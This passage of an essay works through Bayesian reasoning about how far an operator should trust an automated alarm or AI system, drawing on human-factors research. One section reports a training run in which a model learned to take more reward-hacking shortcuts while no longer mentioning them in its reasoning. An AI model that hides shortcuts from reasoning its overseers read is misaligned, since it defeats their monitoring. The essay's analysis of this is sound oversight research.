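An operator can learn most about a system from its confidence figures after finding out whether its verdicts were correct. Suppose a sound system and a faulty one give any particular confidence figure equally often, but the sound system is wrong on 1% of the verdicts it marks as 99% certain and the faulty one on 20%. An error at 99% confidence then has a likelihood ratio of 1/20, and the operator's belief that the system is sound should fall from 90% to 31%. If both systems are wrong on 40% of the verdicts they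 mark as 60% certain, an error at that level is equally likely from either system, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the operator's belief.

Explanations are useful when the operator can check them. If the alarm system classifies an alarm as false because someone opened the kitchen door at 14:03, the operator can look at the door log. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly looked at whether the AI's decision fitted the underlying evidence, and one described trusting it less when the two conflicted. A faulty system is more likely than a sound one to give an explanation that conflicts with the facts, so losing trust over such a conflict is reasonable.

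An explanation that nobody checks may only make the advice more persuasive. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI and gave some of them written explanations. The explanations led people to follow the advice more often, whether or not it was correct. Their decisions still improved, as one would expect when the advice is right 75% of the time, even if people get no better at noticing when it is wrong. Liao and Sundar report abundant evidence that even technically sound explanations can produce too much trust, and describe people new to AI as especially vulnerable.

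### Other people's reports

Reports from other people vary widely in quality, and the operator often has to learn about the system and the person reporting on it at the same time. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, using an invented planet whose news stations reported on which of two policies, blue or green, was better. Each report came from a panel of five experts, who each endorsed one policy. Some stations were helpful, some were random, some were usually wrong, and some were biased towards blue. Each expert on a blue-biased station had a 90% chance of endorsing blue when blue was better, and a 50% chance when green was better.

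An endorsement of blue from the biased station has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8 to 1 in favour of blue. An endorsement of green has a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5 to 1 in favour of green, so the endorsement that goes against the bias is much stronger evidence. If three of the five experts endorse blue and two endorse green, someone who began with no opinion should be about 81% sure that green is better, even though most of the experts endorsed blue.

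The participants were generally good at learning which stations to believe, and Schulz and colleagues found that a Bayesian model described much of this learning. Participants tended to assume at first that a station was helpful. With only noisy feedback about which policy had actually been better, they could still tell helpful stations from lying ones but had trouble detecting the bias.

Operators also get evidence from biased sources. A vendor's praise for its own alarm system is weak evidence, but its admission of a serious flaw is strong evidence. Liao and Sundar recommend what they call expensive trustworthiness cues, which are harder to use deceptively because they take resources to produce. In Bayesian terms, such a cue is useful because the resources required make a bad system less likely to have it. An independent certificate that vendors could simply buy would have a likelihood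 ratio of about 1.

### Counting the same evidence more than once

The operator can multiply the likelihood ratios of several observations only if the observations are independent given the system's condition. If three advisers are each right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question, each one's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. When all three agree and their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 27 to 1, and someone with no prior opinion should be 96% sure of the answer. If two of them copy the third, the combined ratio is still 3 to 1, and that person should be 75% sure.

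Partial copying weakens the evidence from agreement almost as much as full copying does. If the advisers all copy a single opinion on half the questions and answer the rest independently, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of only about 4.4 to 1. They almost never all make the same mistake when they answer independently, so nearly all their unanimous errors come from copying.

In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants who consulted a panel of AI advisers often revised their answers to follow a consensus. Following it made them more accurate in two of the three tasks. How much weight a consensus deserves depends on how often the advisers make the same mistakes, and models trained on much the same data could share many of them.

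Mishra and colleagues used a system that combined an assessment of each car's photographs with an assessment of its specifications. Some participants saw both assessments as well as the overall advice. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, which meant that agreement gave no information about whether the advice was right. Participants who saw the assessments agree still followed the advice more often, while seeing them disagree made no difference to their decisions.

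Agreement had a likelihood ratio of 1 in this experiment, so it should not have changed the participants' trust. They may still have had good reason to think it was informative. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which a system's components disagreed on the same cases that human judges found uncertain, so in most systems agreement between components is probably evidence that the advice is right. The participants' failure to react to disagreement is harder to defend, because anyone who thinks agreement makes the advice more likely to be right must also think disagreement makes it less likely.

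Repeated observations of a single system can have the same problem. Suppose a toaster below a smoke detector sets off ten alarms in a week, and the system wrongly classifies each one as a real fire. An operator with a Beta(8, 2) prior who counted ten separate errors would lower their trust from 80% to 40%. If the system was certain to repeat its first mistake, the ten errors should count as one, and trust in its handling of alarms in general should fall only to about 73%. The repetition is still strong evidence about the toaster, so the operator should expect the system to misclassify the next alarm it causes.

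Most cases are somewhere between full independence and pure repetition. Statisticians often use this approximation for the number of independent cases that n related ones are worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

The correlation here is between the outcomes of any two cases, given the system's overall accuracy. If one storm sets off 100 alarms and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as nine independent outcomes. Even a million alarms from that storm would provide no more evidence than ten independent outcomes, because they would mostly show how the system performs in that storm. An operator would learn more from 20 alarms spread over a year.

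### Evidence from a source that the operator does not fully trust

So far, the operator has known how each kind of evidence arises, for example that a faulty system gives a wrong verdict 40% of the time. In practice someone has to supply such figures, and the operator may doubt them. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, analyse a person who thinks there is a probability τ that an observation arose in the way they have been told, and a probability 1 − τ that it arose in some other way. If σ stands for the stated process and ρ for the alternative, the person should calculate the probability of an observation s under each hypothesis as:

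τ × σ(s | hypothesis) + (1 − τ) × ρ(s | hypothesis)

They then apply Bayes' rule to these mixed probabilities as usual. Here τ measures trust in the source of the evidence, not the operator's trust in the alarm system.

With complete trust, τ is 1 and only the ratio between the probabilities matters. An observation with probabilities of 40% and 20% under two hypotheses should change a belief as much as one with probabilities of 0.04% and 0.02%. Multiplying an observation's probability by the same number under every hypothesis leaves the posterior unchanged, a property Noor and Yang call homogeneity. They prove that someone who violates homogeneity but keeps the other properties of Bayesian updating behaves as if they were using the mixture above. Such a person can look irrational to someone who assumes that they believed what they were told.

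Noor and Yang's example is a text message asking for money. A family member who needs money asks for it with a probability of 2/3, and one who doesn't need it asks with a probability of 1/3. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. The ratio is 2 to 1 in both cases. The message could also be a scam, and scammers always ask for money. The table shows the results when the recipient starts with a 50% probability that the sender needs money and a trust of 0.99 in the source.

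| | Family member | Acquaintance |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio with complete trust | 2 | 2 |
| Belief in need after the request, with complete trust | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Mixed probability of a request if there is need | 0.67 | 0.010198 |
| Mixed probability of a request if there is no need | 0.34 | 0.010099 |
| Belief in need after the request, with trust of 0.99 | 66.3% | 50.2% |
| Trust in the source after the request | 98% | 1.5% |

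The 1% of doubt hardly affects what the recipient learns from the family member's message, but it removes nearly all the value of the acquaintance's. Genuine requests from acquaintances are so rare that a scam is a much likelier explanation, even though the recipient thought a scam very unlikely beforehand. The message itself lowers the recipient's trust in the source from 99% to 1.5%.

This result depends on how the chance of a scam compares with the chance of a genuine request. A 1% chance of a scam is much larger than the chance of a genuine request, which is less than 1 in 5,000. If the chance of a scam were one in a million, the recipient could trust the acquaintance's request almost completely. An operator has the same problem when a diagnostic panel shows a fault code that should appear once in ten years. Unless the panel is extremely reliable, the most likely explanation is a fault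 in the panel.

If the alternative process the operator suspects has nothing to do with the truth, it pulls the likelihood ratio towards 1, and the operator should change their belief in the usual direction but by less. The fallible investigation described earlier works this way, because being right 90% of the time is equivalent to always being right in 80% of cases and tossing a coin in the rest. Noor and Yang show that this kind of distrust always produces conservatism. When people in an experiment update too little, some of them may doubt the figures the researchers gave them. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they did not fully trust such figures.

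An operator who suspects that a vendor hides failures should give less weight to a reported pass but full weight to a reported failure. Suppose reliable alarm systems pass the vendor's test 90% of the time and faulty ones 30% of the time. The operator is 80% sure that the vendor reports the results honestly, and assumes that it otherwise reports a pass whatever happened. A reported pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.92 ÷ 0.44, or about 2.1, instead of the 3 it would have if the operator trusted the vendor completely. A reported failure keeps its full ratio of 1/7, because a dishonest vendor would never report one.

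Two operators who disagree about an alarm system can also come to disagree about a source of information on it. Suppose an inspector declares the system faulty. Both operators think there is a 90% chance that the inspector is right 80% of the time, and a 10% chance that the inspector tossed a coin. By Bayes' rule, an operator who was 90% sure that the system was sound should lower their trust in the inspector from 90% to 82%, while one who was 90% sure that it was faulty should raise it to 93%. Noor and Yang find that people who reason like this can drift, on average, towards what they already strongly believed if the source is more accurate than the alternative they had in mind.

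### When a clean record loses its value

The probabilities behind a piece of evidence can also change without the operator noticing. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an operator might read it for signs of shortcuts. Models sometimes learn in training to earn high scores through shortcuts that don't accomplish the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also penalized writing about them in the reasoning.

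Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, so anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought that its conduct had greatly improved. Meanwhile, features of its solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

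If the reasoning never mentions a shortcut when the model hasn't taken one, the two percentages give a clean record a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.112, or about 9 to 1, in favour of honest work at the start of training, and 1 ÷ 0.364, or less than 3 to 1, by the end. For an operator who thought that the model took shortcuts on 20% of tasks, a clean record would have lowered the probability of a shortcut to about 3% at the start of training, but only to about 8% at the end. The second figure would be higher if the operator also allowed for the increase in shortcuts.

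An operator who had not heard about the penalty would have kept using the old ratio. Reading more of the reasoning would not have helped, because a clean record looks the same whether the model worked honestly or took a shortcut without mentioning it. The operator would have had to examine the solutions themselves, as Google did.

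## Incomplete information

Information completeness is how much of the relevant evidence about a system's performance the operator has obtained. Evidence can be incomplete because the operator has seen too few cases, because the cases they missed differ from the ones they saw, or because the system has never faced some of the conditions it will work in. More checks of the usual kind solve the first problem. If the sample is skewed, they only make the operator more confident in a wrong estimate. They also provide little evidence about untested conditions, such as storms when every check takes place in calm weather.

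A display that gives one overall figure for uncertainty hides where the uncertainty comes from. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, by Marusich, Files and colleagues, lists "incomplete" as one of eight categories of imperfect information, which also include "corrupt" and "inconsistent". Marusich and colleagues suggest that a system could show people how much each category and source adds to the uncertainty.

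### The balance and weight of evidence

Suppose one operator has seen the alarm system get four verdicts out of five right, and another has seen it get 80 out of 100 right. Both started with a flat prior, Beta(1, 1). The first operator's posterior trust is 71%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The second's is 79%, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

The two records have the same proportion of right verdicts, but the second contains 20 times as much evidence. The economist John Maynard Keynes discussed this difference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). The probability of a conclusion depends on the balance of evidence for and against it, while what Keynes called weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. A new piece of relevant evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

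Keynes compares two urns, one containing black and white balls in equal numbers and the other containing them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but it has more weight in the first. An alarm system that was right half the time in a long trial differs in the same way from one that nobody has tested. Keynes still had this distinction in mind when he wrote the *General Theory*. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts that he added a footnote to explain that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable".

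The standard deviation usually falls as the weight of evidence grows, but Keynes pointed out that both can rise together. If an operator with a flat prior sees eight right verdicts in a row, their trust is 90%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. If the ninth verdict is wrong, trust falls to 82% and the standard deviation rises to 11 points. The operator has more evidence than before but is less sure of the system's accuracy, because the error makes it plausible again that the system is mediocre.

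Keynes also described weight in two slightly different ways. At the start of his chapter it is a comparison of relevant knowledge with relevant ignorance, and by the end it is the amount of relevant evidence. Suppose an operator learns that the alarm system has 12 modes and that all their checks were in one of them. They now have more evidence, but they also know it is a smaller share of the relevant information than they had assumed. Information completeness is closer to Keynes's first description.

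### A measure of uncertainty

The computer scientist Audun Jøsang devised a system called subjective logic, which keeps weight visible by splitting an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three parts add up to 1. After r right verdicts and w wrong ones, with n verdicts in total, they are:

- belief = r ÷ (n + 2)
- disbelief = w ÷ (n + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 ÷ (n + 2)

The uncertainty is 0.29 after four right verdicts out of five and 0.02 after 80 out of 100. To get a single probability, the operator divides the uncertainty between the other two parts. An even split gives 71% in the first case and 79% in the second, the same as the flat prior.

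The 2 in these formulas is the strength of the flat prior, so the uncertainty is also the share of posterior trust that still comes from the prior. It depends only on the number of cases, which makes it a better measure of the weight of evidence than the standard deviation. In the example of the ninth verdict, the uncertainty fell from 0.20 to 0.18 even though the standard deviation rose. But every case counts equally, so 100 verdicts from one storm would reduce the uncertainty as much as 100 spread over a year. It also doesn't show which cases are missing.

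### Strength and weight in people's judgements

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued that people respond mainly to how extreme the evidence is, which they called its strength, and too little to its weight. In a letter of recommendation, strength is how warm the letter is and weight is how credible the writer is.

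Suppose an alarm system is equally likely to have an accuracy of 60% or 40%. Each right verdict favours 60% by a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and each wrong verdict favours 40% by the same ratio, so a right verdict and a wrong one cancel. Three right verdicts out of three make the 60% accuracy 77% probable, and so do 18 right verdicts and 15 wrong ones. The first record looks much more impressive because its success rate is 100%, compared with 55% for the second.

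Tversky (1990) reports in *Decision Under Conflict* that people misjudged problems of this general form as expected. They were overconfident after small samples with extreme proportions and underconfident after large samples with moderate ones. Tversky used this to reconcile two older findings that had seemed to conflict. Conservatism had appeared in experiments with large samples of moderate evidence, whereas researchers had been too confident that striking results from small studies would replicate.

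Another of these experiments asked people to predict their own choices in a series of games and the choices of someone they had met briefly. They were slightly underconfident about themselves and clearly overconfident about the other person. An operator who has watched a vendor's short demonstration knows the alarm system about as well as these people knew each other, and may well trust it too much if it got all five verdicts in the demonstration right. An operator who has watched it get 800 of 1,000 verdicts right may be less confident in that 80% accuracy than they should be.

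### Checking only the outputs that look odd

Nobody can investigate every alarm, so operators tend to look into the verdicts that seem strange. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time. Half of its errors look odd to the operator, as do 5% of its right verdicts, and the operator checks all the odd ones and nothing else. Out of 1,000 verdicts, the results would be:

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
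|---|---|---|---|
| Looks odd, checked | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| Looks ordinary, not checked | 855 | 50 | 94% |
| All verdicts | 900 | 100 | 90% |

An operator who treated the checked verdicts as a fair sample would conclude that a system with 90% accuracy was right less than half the time. Checking more verdicts in the same way would not correct the error. After 950 checks, the standard deviation of the operator's estimate would be under two percentage points, but the estimate would still be more than 40 points too low.

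If the operator knew how often each kind of verdict looks odd, they could correct the estimate with odds:

true odds of a right verdict = odds among checked verdicts × (share of errors checked ÷ share of right verdicts checked)

Suppose an operator checks only the verdicts that look odd, and finds 45 right and 50 wrong. If 50% of errors and 5% of right verdicts look odd, the odds that any given verdict is right are 45/50 × 0.50/0.05, or 9 to 1, which is 90%. The operator needs the ratio between those two percentages to calculate this, but cannot get it from the checked verdicts alone. If they thought errors were only five times as likely as right verdicts to look odd, when the true ratio is ten, they would arrive at 82%. To find out what share of errors look odd, they must also find some errors that look ordinary.

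A better remedy is to check some ordinary-looking verdicts at random. If the operator checks 100 of the 905 and finds 94 right, they can estimate the system's accuracy on the whole batch by weighting each group's accuracy by its size. The estimate is 9.5% × 47% + 90.5% × 94%, or about 90%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. Without the random checks, they would know only that the accuracy was between 4.5%, if every unchecked verdict was wrong, and 95%, if every one was right.

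The 47% is still useful as the trust an operator should place in a verdict that looks odd. They should trust an ordinary-looking verdict at 94%, and use the 90% only before they have seen the verdict. An operator who knows all this should keep investigating the odd verdicts, because they account for half of the errors.

Records can also have gaps because someone else chose what to include. If a vendor leaves out failures, for example, the operator has a reason to distrust the vendor.

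### Seeing outcomes only after relying on the system

At some sites, the operator learns whether the system's verdict was right only if they acted on it. An operator who stops relying on the system therefore gets no more evidence about its accuracy.

Suppose an operator starts with 80% trust and a prior strength of 10, and relies on the system only while that trust exceeds their own accuracy of 75%. The system is right 90% of the time. If its first verdict is wrong, trust falls to 73%, and the operator goes back to judging alarms alone and gets no further evidence about the system. Early errors like this would eventually lead about 26% of such operators to stop relying on the system, although it is more accurate than they are. If the system were right only 60% of the time, all of them would eventually stop. Operators in this situation therefore tend to correct excessive trust, but can remain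 too distrustful indefinitely.

Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. The operators in the example applied Bayes' rule correctly. Whether they saw the next outcome depended only on outcomes they had already seen, so their trust is what the evidence supports and needs no correction. Their mistake, if they made one, was to treat each alarm as a separate decision and ignore what they could learn by relying on the system. They could avoid the hot stove effect by keeping the system running in the background and comparing its verdicts with what they find when they investigate alarms themselves.

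A correction is necessary if the operator chooses which verdicts to rely on by how plausible they look. An operator who accepts only the ordinary-looking verdicts, and learns only how those turned out, will see an accuracy of 94%, while a colleague who checks the odd ones would see 47% for the same system.

### Conditions nobody has tested

Suppose an operator has checked 200 of a system's verdicts in dry weather and found 190 right, but one alarm in ten at the site happens during a storm. The operator's trust in the dry-weather verdicts should be about 95%. The system's accuracy in storms could in principle be anything, so its overall accuracy could range from about 85% to 95%. Another 2,000 checks in dry weather would not narrow that range unless the operator has some reason to think that performance in one kind of weather predicts performance in the other.

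The overall figure is of little use to an operator who can see what the weather is. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how far a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions and modes. An operator who trusts the alarm system at 93% in all weather is too cautious on dry days and may be far too confident in storms.

In 1998, Marvin Cohen, Raja Parasuraman and Jared Freeman proposed an account that ties trust to context. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe it as combining a qualitative argument about how the system will perform in a particular context with a quantitative estimate of the probability that its actions will be correct, given the system and the situation. According to the account, people wrongly accept or reject a decision aid's output because they don't understand when the aid does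 well and when it does badly, not because they trust it too much or too little in general.

For the alarm system, such an argument might be that the system recognises burnt toast by comparing the smoke detector with a heat sensor, so its verdict on this kitchen alarm is probably right. Writing the argument out shows that it assumes the heat sensor works. If the sensor has failed, the 190 right verdicts are evidence about a situation the operator is no longer in. An argument is incomplete when it leaves out a condition that affects whether the system will be right, even if a very large number of checked verdicts support it.

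The argument helps the operator decide which past cases bear on the present one, and Bayes' rule then gives the change in trust. The argument also helps the operator choose what to check next. For example, an operator who realises that everything depends on the heat sensor can learn more from unplugging it once than from another 50 routine checks.

The account's weakness is that an argument covers only the conditions someone has thought of. Wang and Pinto mention work that used the crash of Air France flight 447 to illustrate a logic of pilots' beliefs. That work describes a situation, increasingly common in aviation, in which the pilot does not know the state of the aircraft and does not know that they do not know it. Such a pilot would see no gap in their argument for trusting the instruments.

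Manufacturers' tests reduce the number of unknown conditions but cannot eliminate them. Wang and Pinto cite a prediction that an autonomous car would have to drive billions of miles before anyone could be confident of its safety statistics. Simulation is cheaper but usually cannot test every input. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has some property, covers every environment in the model, but not those the modellers left out.

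Random checks can miss rare conditions. A condition that affects 1% of alarms has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 of them. Operators can estimate the share of future cases that will be of a kind not yet seen by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of cases seen. The statistician I. J. Good developed this method from an idea of Alan Turing's. If an operator has logged the causes of 200 alarms, and six of those causes came up only once, about 3% of future alarms should have a new cause. This assumes that future alarms come from the same mixture as past ones, so the estimate doesn't apply after a change such as adding a new wing to the building.

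Conditions can also change after the operator has learned to trust the system. Marusich and colleagues warn that an AI system's reliability may shift quickly in a changing environment, and that people's trust tends to lag behind. One response is to show operators more about the present case. *A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents* (de Visser, Cohen and colleagues, 2014) proposes displays that help operators judge how trustworthy a system actually is. The alarm system might, for example, notify the operator that the present combination of sensor readings has never occurred in testing.

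### Should missing information lower trust?

With less evidence, an operator's trust stays closer to where it started, whether that was high or low, so knowing little about a system is not in itself a reason to trust it less. In the flat-prior example, trust was lower after five cases (71%) than after 100 (79%) only because it started at 50%. If both operators had started at 95% with a prior strength of 10, the one who saw four right verdicts out of five would end at 90%, and the one who saw 80 out of 100 would end at 81%.

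Missing information should generally widen the operator's uncertainty without changing the level of trust, because ignorance of a system's faults does not cause the system to have any. This principle fails in two situations.

Missing information is sometimes evidence. Suppose vendors publish storm results for 80% of sound systems and 40% of faulty ones. The absence of results has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 1/3, so an operator who was 90% sure that the system was sound should drop to 75%. This update depends on why the results are missing. If the vendor went out of business before the storm season, their absence is no evidence against the system.

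The reply also fails when trust is already close to 100%, because the system's true accuracy can't be much higher than that but could be much lower. Suppose an operator has found the system 99% accurate in dry weather and thinks its accuracy in storms is equally likely to be anything from 80% to 100%. Their trust in a storm should then be 90%. They could keep it at 99% only if they thought the system was almost certainly perfect in storms, with a small chance of being terrible, and few operators would have grounds to think that.

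The harm done by errors affects reliance. For a single alarm, the operator needs only the probability that the verdict is right and how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be. The spread of the operator's belief about the system's accuracy starts to matter when many decisions depend on that accuracy. Compare a system known to be 95% accurate with one that is equally likely to be 90% or 100% accurate. Trust in the next verdict is 95% for both. Over 1,000 alarms, the first should make about 50 errors, while the second will make either about 100 or none. Suppose the fire brigade will stop responding after more than 80 errors. This will almost never happen with the first system but has about a one in two chance of happening with the second. An operator can therefore reasonably refuse to rely on the second system while trusting its next verdict as much as the first's.

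People are also reluctant to bet when they know that information is missing, even if the stakes are small. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg posed, most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from a box with 50 red and 50 green balls than from a box with an unknown mixture. A manuscript attached to Tversky's report describes an experiment in which 184 people could win $5 by guessing either whether a random stock would rise tomorrow or whether it had risen yesterday. They could not look up yesterday's price. The chances were about equal, but 67% preferred to bet on tomorrow. According to the manuscript, this is because people dislike betting where they feel ignorant, especially if others have the information.

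An operator who knows that the vendor has many test results the operator has never seen may therefore avoid the system while still thinking it as accurate as before. The same manuscript found that feeling knowledgeable had the opposite effect. When people felt confident of an answer, they chose to bet on it rather than on a lottery 70% of the time, even though the lottery's chance of winning was six percentage points higher than their stated confidence. In a study of football predictions, people won 64% of their bets on their own judgement but would have won 73% of the matched lotteries. Expert operators may similarly prefer their own judgement to that of a system they admit is slightly better.

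### Imprecise probabilities

Some philosophers and statisticians think the dispute arises from representing ignorance with a single number. An operator who knows nothing about a system and one who has seen it get 500 verdicts out of 1,000 right would both report 50%. Karl Popper considered it a paradox that so much evidence could leave a probability unchanged. Supporters of imprecise probabilities would have the operator report a range of probabilities instead.

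The statistician Peter Walley developed one way to calculate the range, which is to update every Beta prior of strength 2, whatever its level. After r right verdicts out of n, posterior trust runs from r ÷ (n + 2) to (r + 2) ÷ (n + 2). With no evidence, the range is 0 to 100%. After 500 right verdicts out of 1,000, it has narrowed around 50%, to between 49.9% and 50.1%. Four out of five gives 57% to 86%, and 80 out of 100 gives 78% to 80%.

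The width of the range is 2 ÷ (n + 2), which equals Jøsang's uncertainty. *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* (Peden, 2018) defends a similar idea from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, that the degree of imprecision measures Keynes's weight, and uses it to answer Popper's paradox.

Using a range instead of a single estimate can change whether an operator relies on the system. After eight correct verdicts out of nine, a flat prior gives an estimate of 82%, so an operator who is right 75% of the time alone should rely on the system. The corresponding range is 73% to 91%, and a cautious operator who decides by the bottom of the range would not rely on the system yet. This is the strongest argument that missing information should lower trust, because deciding this way with little evidence leads to less reliance than using the single estimate, even for one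 ordinary alarm.

The cautious rule can lead an operator to turn down a certain gain, as the philosopher Adam Elga showed with a pair of bets. In the alarm example, one bet wins $15 if the next verdict is right and loses $10 if it is wrong. The other wins $15 if the verdict is wrong and loses $10 if it is right. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But an operator whose range is 0 to 100%, and who considers each bet separately, will turn down both, because each is a sure loss at one end of the range. Defenders can answer that the operator should consider the bets together or follow a less cautious rule, but they disagree on which.

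The range also depends heavily on the choice of strength 2. If the operator allowed priors of every strength, some would be too strong to move however much evidence came in, and the range would stay at 0 to 100%. So the operator has to assume something about how fast to learn before they can use a range to express how little they know. They can still use the range to decide where more checks are needed, and go by the single number when an alarm is ringing.

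## Time pressure

An operator with a queue of alarms may check fewer verdicts than usual or learn less from the ones they check, and both affect their trust in the system. They may also accept verdicts they would normally investigate, but this could be due to a lack of time rather than a change in trust. A higher acceptance rate among hurried operators is therefore not enough to tell which of these has happened.

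### Gathering less evidence and discounting it

An operator with a Beta(8, 2) prior should lower their trust from 80% to 70% after ten verdicts, six right and four wrong. A hurried operator who has time to check only three of the ten, and finds two right and one wrong, would lower it only to about 77%. Another who sees all ten but gives each half its proper weight, so that they count as three right and two wrong, would lower it to about 73%.

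| | Evidence counted | Posterior | Posterior trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use of ten cases | 6 right, 4 wrong | Beta(14, 6) | 70% |
| Only three cases checked | 2 right, 1 wrong | Beta(10, 3) | 77% |
| Ten cases at half weight | 3 right, 2 wrong | Beta(11, 4) | 73% |

Both hurried operators stay closer to their prior trust of 80%, but for different reasons. The one who checked three verdicts followed Bayes' rule correctly, and 77% is the right level of trust given only those three. The one who saw all ten had enough evidence to lower their trust to 70% but did not fully use it.

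Checking only a few cases keeps trust near the prior on average, but the result depends heavily on which cases the operator checks. An operator who picks three of these ten verdicts at random has a one in two chance of finding two right and one wrong, and a one in six chance of finding all three right. Finding all three right would raise their trust to 85%, although checking all ten would have lowered it.

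Discounting is more predictable. If each case gets a weight k between 0 and 1, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a + k × r, b + k × w) after r right verdicts and w wrong ones. With k at 0.5, ten cases move trust as far as five fully weighted ones with the same success rate. Discounting is sensible if haste makes the evidence less reliable. An operator who skims ten incident reports may misread some, and should give them less weight than ten read carefully. If a screen clearly shows which verdicts were right, halving their weight is a mistake. People often discount evidence even when they have plenty of time, so an experiment must include people who were not rushed to show that haste caused the discounting.

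Hurried people may discount some cases more than others. In an experiment in *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure*, people made choices about a changing display of dots, and the most recent dots influenced them most. The influence of earlier dots fell off more steeply under greater time pressure. In a second experiment, though, the latest dots had the most influence in only one condition.

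If operators treat verdicts like this, the order of the evidence affects their trust. Suppose each verdict gets 80% of the weight of the one after it, while the Beta(8, 2) prior keeps its full weight. Six right verdicts followed by four wrong ones would lower trust to 66%, which is lower than the full evidence justifies. If the four wrong verdicts came first, trust would end at 81%.

Hurried people usually take in less evidence, so it is hard to show that they also give less weight to the evidence they do take in. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* comes fairly close. Its participants already knew how a set of causes and effects were related, and had to draw conclusions from them before a deadline. Shorter deadlines made their answers faster and less accurate. Since the deadlines did not change what participants knew about the causes, the loss of accuracy probably came from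 how they reasoned. But less accurate answers can be either too extreme or too cautious, so this does not directly show that haste makes people give evidence less weight.

The two problems also need different remedies once the rush is over. The operator who checked three verdicts can check the other seven, find four right and three wrong, and reach the 70% they would have reached without the rush. The operator who discounted all ten has nothing left to check, so they would have to reweigh the same results properly, without counting them again as new evidence.

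### When a check is worth its cost

Time pressure can also change what an operator does without changing their trust at all. Suppose accepting a wrong verdict costs 100, in whatever units the operator cares about, and checking a verdict costs 5. Assume for now that a check always finds an error and corrects it. Accepting a verdict unchecked then has an expected cost of 100 × (1 − trust), so checking pays whenever:

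trust < 1 − (cost of a check ÷ cost of accepting a wrong verdict)

With these costs, the operator should check any verdict they trust at less than 95%. If time pressure raises the cost of a check to 40, they should check only verdicts they trust at less than 60%. An operator whose trust is 70% should therefore check when there is plenty of time and stop checking when there is not, even though their trust in the system hasn't changed.

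A strict time limit has the same effect as a higher cost per check. Suppose ten alarms arrive together and the operator has time to check only three. They trust three of the verdicts at 45%, 50% and 55%, and the rest at 65% or more. They should check the three they trust least, because each of those checks saves an expected 45 or more, while any other saves at most 35. They would make the same choice with no time limit if each check cost 40.

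Assuming that checks never fail overstates their value. If the operator's investigations reach the right conclusion 90% of the time, and a mistake in either direction carries a loss of 100, each checked alarm still has an expected loss of 10 from mistakes. Checking is then worthwhile below 85% trust when the check itself adds a loss of 5, and below 50% when it adds 40. Hurried investigations probably are less accurate as well as adding a larger loss. If they were right only 70% of the time and each added a loss of 40, the operator should accept any verdict they trusted at more than 30%.

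The rule also leaves out what the operator learns from a check. An operator who has stopped checking at 70% trust will not notice if the system's accuracy drops to 50%, even though perfect checks would then be worth making even at a cost of 40. Operators who learn about the system only by checking can therefore get stuck with too much trust, the reverse of the hot stove effect, in which operators who learn only by relying on the system can get stuck with too little.

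Researchers sometimes use checking to measure trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of such measures, describes double-checking as a sign of distrust but adds that people weigh it against the effort and lost time. Some experimenters add an artificial penalty, such as 30 seconds per check. By the rule above, a larger penalty should reduce checking even if trust stays the same, so counting checks is a fair way to compare people's trust only when each check takes them the same time and effort.

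Whether a check is worthwhile depends as much on the penalty for an error as on the penalty for checking. If a wrong verdict carried a penalty of 800 instead of 100, a check with a penalty of 40 would be worthwhile at any trust below 95%. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) compared people who made diagnoses with AI support under low and raised stakes. The raised-stakes group took significantly longer over each diagnosis, but the median trust score was 3.38 in both groups. This is consistent with higher stakes changing the decision to check without changing trust, although taking longer does not prove that people checked the advice more thoroughly.

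Another way to encourage checking is to make users wait before they decide. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users whose trust was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds between seeing an AI's recommendation and making their final decision. This reduced over-reliance and made their decisions more accurate, perhaps because thinking about the advice took no extra time when they had to wait anyway. In another condition, users whose trust was below 5 waited ten seconds before the recommendation appeared, which did not help.

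### Do people rely on automation more when they are rushed?

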